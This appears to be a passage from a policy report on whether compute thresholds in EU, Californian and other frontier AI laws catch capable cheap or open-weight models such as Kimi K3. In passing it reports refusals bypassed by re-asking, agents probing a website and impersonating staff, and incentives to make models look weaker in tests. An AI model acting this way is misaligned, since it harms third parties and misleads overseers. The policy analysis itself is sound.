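| Model | Released | Estimated training FLOP | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
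| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score with about one eighty-sixth of the computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the original GPT-4 by 20 points with a fifth of GPT-4's computation. GPT-4 was above 10^25 FLOP when negotiators chose that figure as the EU threshold, but some much stronger models now fall below it.

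These gaps are too big for efficient training alone to explain. The Grok 4 estimate may be badly off, and xAI may have wasted computation. Distillation is another possible reason, since a developer that trains on the answers of a rival's model benefits from computation that counts towards the rival's total. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If he is right, Kimi's ability comes partly from Anthropic's training runs, but no threshold now in force would count them towards Moonshot's total.

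Computation used to run a model widens the gap further. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who runs it 22 times has a 90% chance of at least one success, without training the model further. On a real network, defenders might notice the failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, so extra attempts are getting easier to buy.

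### How far open models trail

Most of the capable models below the American threshold have open weights. In 2026 they were a few months behind the best closed models, though estimates differ. Exempting them would do little harm if they were years behind.

| Source and date | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro on a range of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Capabilities index, average since January | 4 months |
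| UK AISI, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and UK AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute. The two later Epoch figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

The disagreement comes partly from the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on those with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the longer lag is probably the more accurate measure of general ability.

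For catastrophic risk, the cyber results are more relevant than a general average. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from seven months earlier on the long ones. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025. It warned that the comparison does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

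Measuring the lag in ability also understates how attractive open models are to criminals, because their safeguards are easier to defeat. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got it to comply by asking again a few times. A 100-million-token attack run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone who is refused by a closed model may do better with a weaker model that is cheap and complies with the request.

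Firefox's programmers publish the code that repairs a security flaw before users receive the update. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had used these published repairs to build working one-click attacks against six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. It is hard to establish how much computation Z.ai used to train GLM-5.3, but Epoch estimated that the company's December 2025 model took 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP. GLM-5.3 would have needed more than 20 times that amount to fall under any of the three state laws.

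The harm exempt models cause is only part of the effect of exempting them, because defenders use open models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, when OpenAI's system breached Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro under four laws

Kimi K3 is near the top of the market but outside most of the rules. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a test of website design when it came out on July 16, 2026. In a broader ranking of text answers, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40% less.

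Kimi K3 did less well at hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes asked models to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. The strongest closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. On a simulated corporate network, K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and its one complete success on the network suggests that it can attack a small, badly defended company without human help once someone has let it in.

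The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model scored 81% on a hacking test on which its predecessor had scored 33%. The model would have scored 90.5% if Moonshot had not removed material on cyberattacks from its training. The company gave up about a sixth of the improvement for safety, then published the weights in November.

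Whether the laws apply to Moonshot AI's K3 model depends on how many tokens it was trained on, which the company's model description omits. *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Only active parameters count in the usual formula for training compute, so each trillion training tokens took about 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP. K3 would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion.

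The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, and Epoch's estimate for K2.5 implies a total of about 30 trillion. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as K2.5, it would have taken about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice the EU's threshold and about a fifth of California's. Reinforcement learning could add a lot, but it would have to roughly quintuple the total to reach California's threshold.

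| Law | Likely position of Kimi K3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full duties for models with systemic risk | Probably above 10^25 FLOP, which also rules out the open-source exemption |
| California, SB 53 | No duties | Probably below 10^26 FLOP |
| New York and Illinois, from January 2027 | No duties | Probably below 10^26 FLOP |

K3.1 Pro probably has the same status, unless Moonshot trained it with several times as much computation. Even above 10^26 FLOP, Moonshot would have had only California's lighter duties in 2026, because its 2025 revenue was almost certainly far below $500 million. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot's sales were running at just over $100 million a year in early March.

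Europe's wider coverage matters only if the Commission can enforce its rules against a company in Beijing, and even then people would keep the model weights they had already downloaded.

### Incidents at covered and exempt developers

Nobody seems to have sorted the AI incidents of 2026 by whether the law covered the developer. The clearest disclosures involve OpenAI, which is large enough that every duty in SB 53 applies to it. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by mid-October.

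Even if covered developers account for most recorded incidents, they may not cause most of the harm. They have more users, run more agents, test them more closely, and have staff who write up what went wrong, so their incidents are more likely to be recorded. Z.ai and Moonshot can't see what users do when they run the weights on their own computers. An attack that used a downloaded model might never appear in an incident list, or might be listed as an ordinary crime.

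Some incidents fit neither group. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* described three October incidents in which AI agents probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. The agents were part of an alignment test involving another company, Trajectory Labs, and reached no private data. The frontier laws place duties on whoever trained the model, so a firm that runs a badly contained test on someone else's model has no duties under them.

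Covered developers also do not have to report every incident. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) note in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that SB 53 sets a high bar for reportable incidents, requiring death, injury, catastrophic harm, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk. Their comparison with earlier drafts suggests that legislators raised the bar before passing the bill. An incident in which an agent impersonates someone but steals nothing would probably not qualify, regardless of who trained the model. For learning from near misses, the narrow definition of an incident may matter more than the size thresholds.

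So far there is little sign of wider harm from either group. Epoch's polls of American adults showed no detectable rise in cyber incidents between June and September 2026. Polls can reveal a large rise in password theft, but not whether a rare catastrophe has become more likely.

### The argument over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk because the link between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) makes a similar case, pointing to training methods that achieve more with less computation and to developers who keep secret how much they use.

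Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds for a more limited purpose, as a first filter. They argued that officials can measure training computation early and cheaply, and that the models it catches should then go through closer tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws on their work to compare possible levels. In 2024, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP was above any existing model. A threshold of 10^25 might already have missed some dangerous capabilities, and one of 10^24 would have been the most cautious but would have burdened many harmless models.

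Later evidence supports Hooker on general ability. Grok 4, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same on Epoch's index, but a regulator ranking them by training computation would have put Grok 4 far above the other two. The cyber tests give more support to Heim and Koessler. The models that first showed the jump in cyber ability in April came from developers with enormous computing budgets, and K3 had not caught up three months later. A compute filter seems decent at finding where a dangerous skill will first appear, but poor at finding everyone who will have it a year later.

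Even Heim and Koessler's argument does not support the American laws as written. They treat a compute threshold as a first filter, which needs a second stage, but in all three states it is the only test of the model itself. A model below 10^26 FLOP is not examined further, however good it is at hacking. The EU comes closer to their design. Its threshold is lower, developers can contest the result, and regulators can designate models below the threshold.

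### Which remedies last

The proposed remedies are to update the threshold, or to base coverage on what models can do or on what companies spend.

Updating the threshold is the simplest option, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends being ready to replace the metric as well as the number. But legislation is slow. If California's Department of Technology recommends a change in January 2027 and legislators pass it that year, it might take effect in January 2028, about two and a quarter years after the governor signed SB 53. By then, the computation needed for a given ability would have fallen about 12-fold at the threefold annual rate, or 8-fold at Moonshot's rate. Restoring the original coverage would take a threshold of roughly 10^25 FLOP, which would start going out of date immediately. A regulator with the power to change the threshold without new legislation could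 act within months, but California's legislators took that power out of the bill. That power would also attract lobbying, which in the tariff data seemed to work best where officials decided case by case.

Designation by capability does not become outdated in this way, since a model that can take over a corporate network meets the test whatever it cost to train. Some testing can be done quickly, which partly answers the usual objection that testing takes too long. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 a week after its release and four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights, so a regulator with legal powers could have had some results in time. The results were limited, though, because the hosting arrangements let the institutes run only a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark. A developer that releases its weights on the first day would leave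 no time to test the model first. Designation also gives companies a reason to make a model look weaker in tests than it is.

Spending thresholds apply to companies rather than individual models. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the largest developers as organisations, with a firm's yearly spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. Such a test is hard to escape through distillation, heavy use of computation after training or a smaller final training run, because it counts spending on all of these. It also covers models that a developer uses only in-house.

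As spending rises, a fixed spending threshold covers more developers, whereas a fixed capability test covers fewer over time. Anthropic's yearly spending on computation rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion in late 2026. Counting computation alone, a $1 billion threshold would have missed the company in 2023. Anthropic now spends almost 40 times that amount, and the threshold would have begun to cover much smaller developers as well. For safety, covering too many developers is better than covering too few. But a spending test does little about cheap, capable models. At the price used throughout this report, K3's training run would have cost about $27 million if the estimate of 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP is right.

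| Test | When training becomes more efficient | When developers spend more | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Misses more capable models | Covers more models | Nobody corrects it |
| Compute threshold that regulators update | Can keep pace | Can keep pace | Slow in California, and open to lobbying |
| Designation by capability | Still covers them | No effect | Needs good tests before release |
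| Developer's total spending | Misses efficient newcomers | Covers more developers | Ignores what the model can do |

Spending and capability tests miss different cases, so a law could use both and apply when either is met. The leading developers would be covered because of their size, and a cheap model would be covered if testing showed it had dangerous capabilities. In California, the main duties apply only to developers that meet both of the state's own two tests.

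### Compliance so far

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules for general-purpose models seems to have led to a fine or a court ruling by early December 2026. The California law had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to penalise model developers for four. Those periods are too short to conclude much from the lack of fines or rulings, particularly in the EU.

Anyone can check whether a large developer has posted on its website the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and the developer must publish any change within 30 days with its reasons. It is harder to judge whether the framework reduces risk. As Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, the law requires a company to follow its framework but does not specify which standards the framework must contain. A developer can therefore comply while promising very little, and it takes on more legal risk by promising more. Because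 legislators dropped the audits, outsiders depend mainly on whistleblowers to learn whether a company keeps its promises.

Better data should be available from January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing a yearly anonymized summary of the incidents developers report. Without names, it will be hard to compare large and small developers unless the office says which class of developer filed each report. A summary with no incidents would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that covered models caused no serious harm or that the definition excluded the serious cases.
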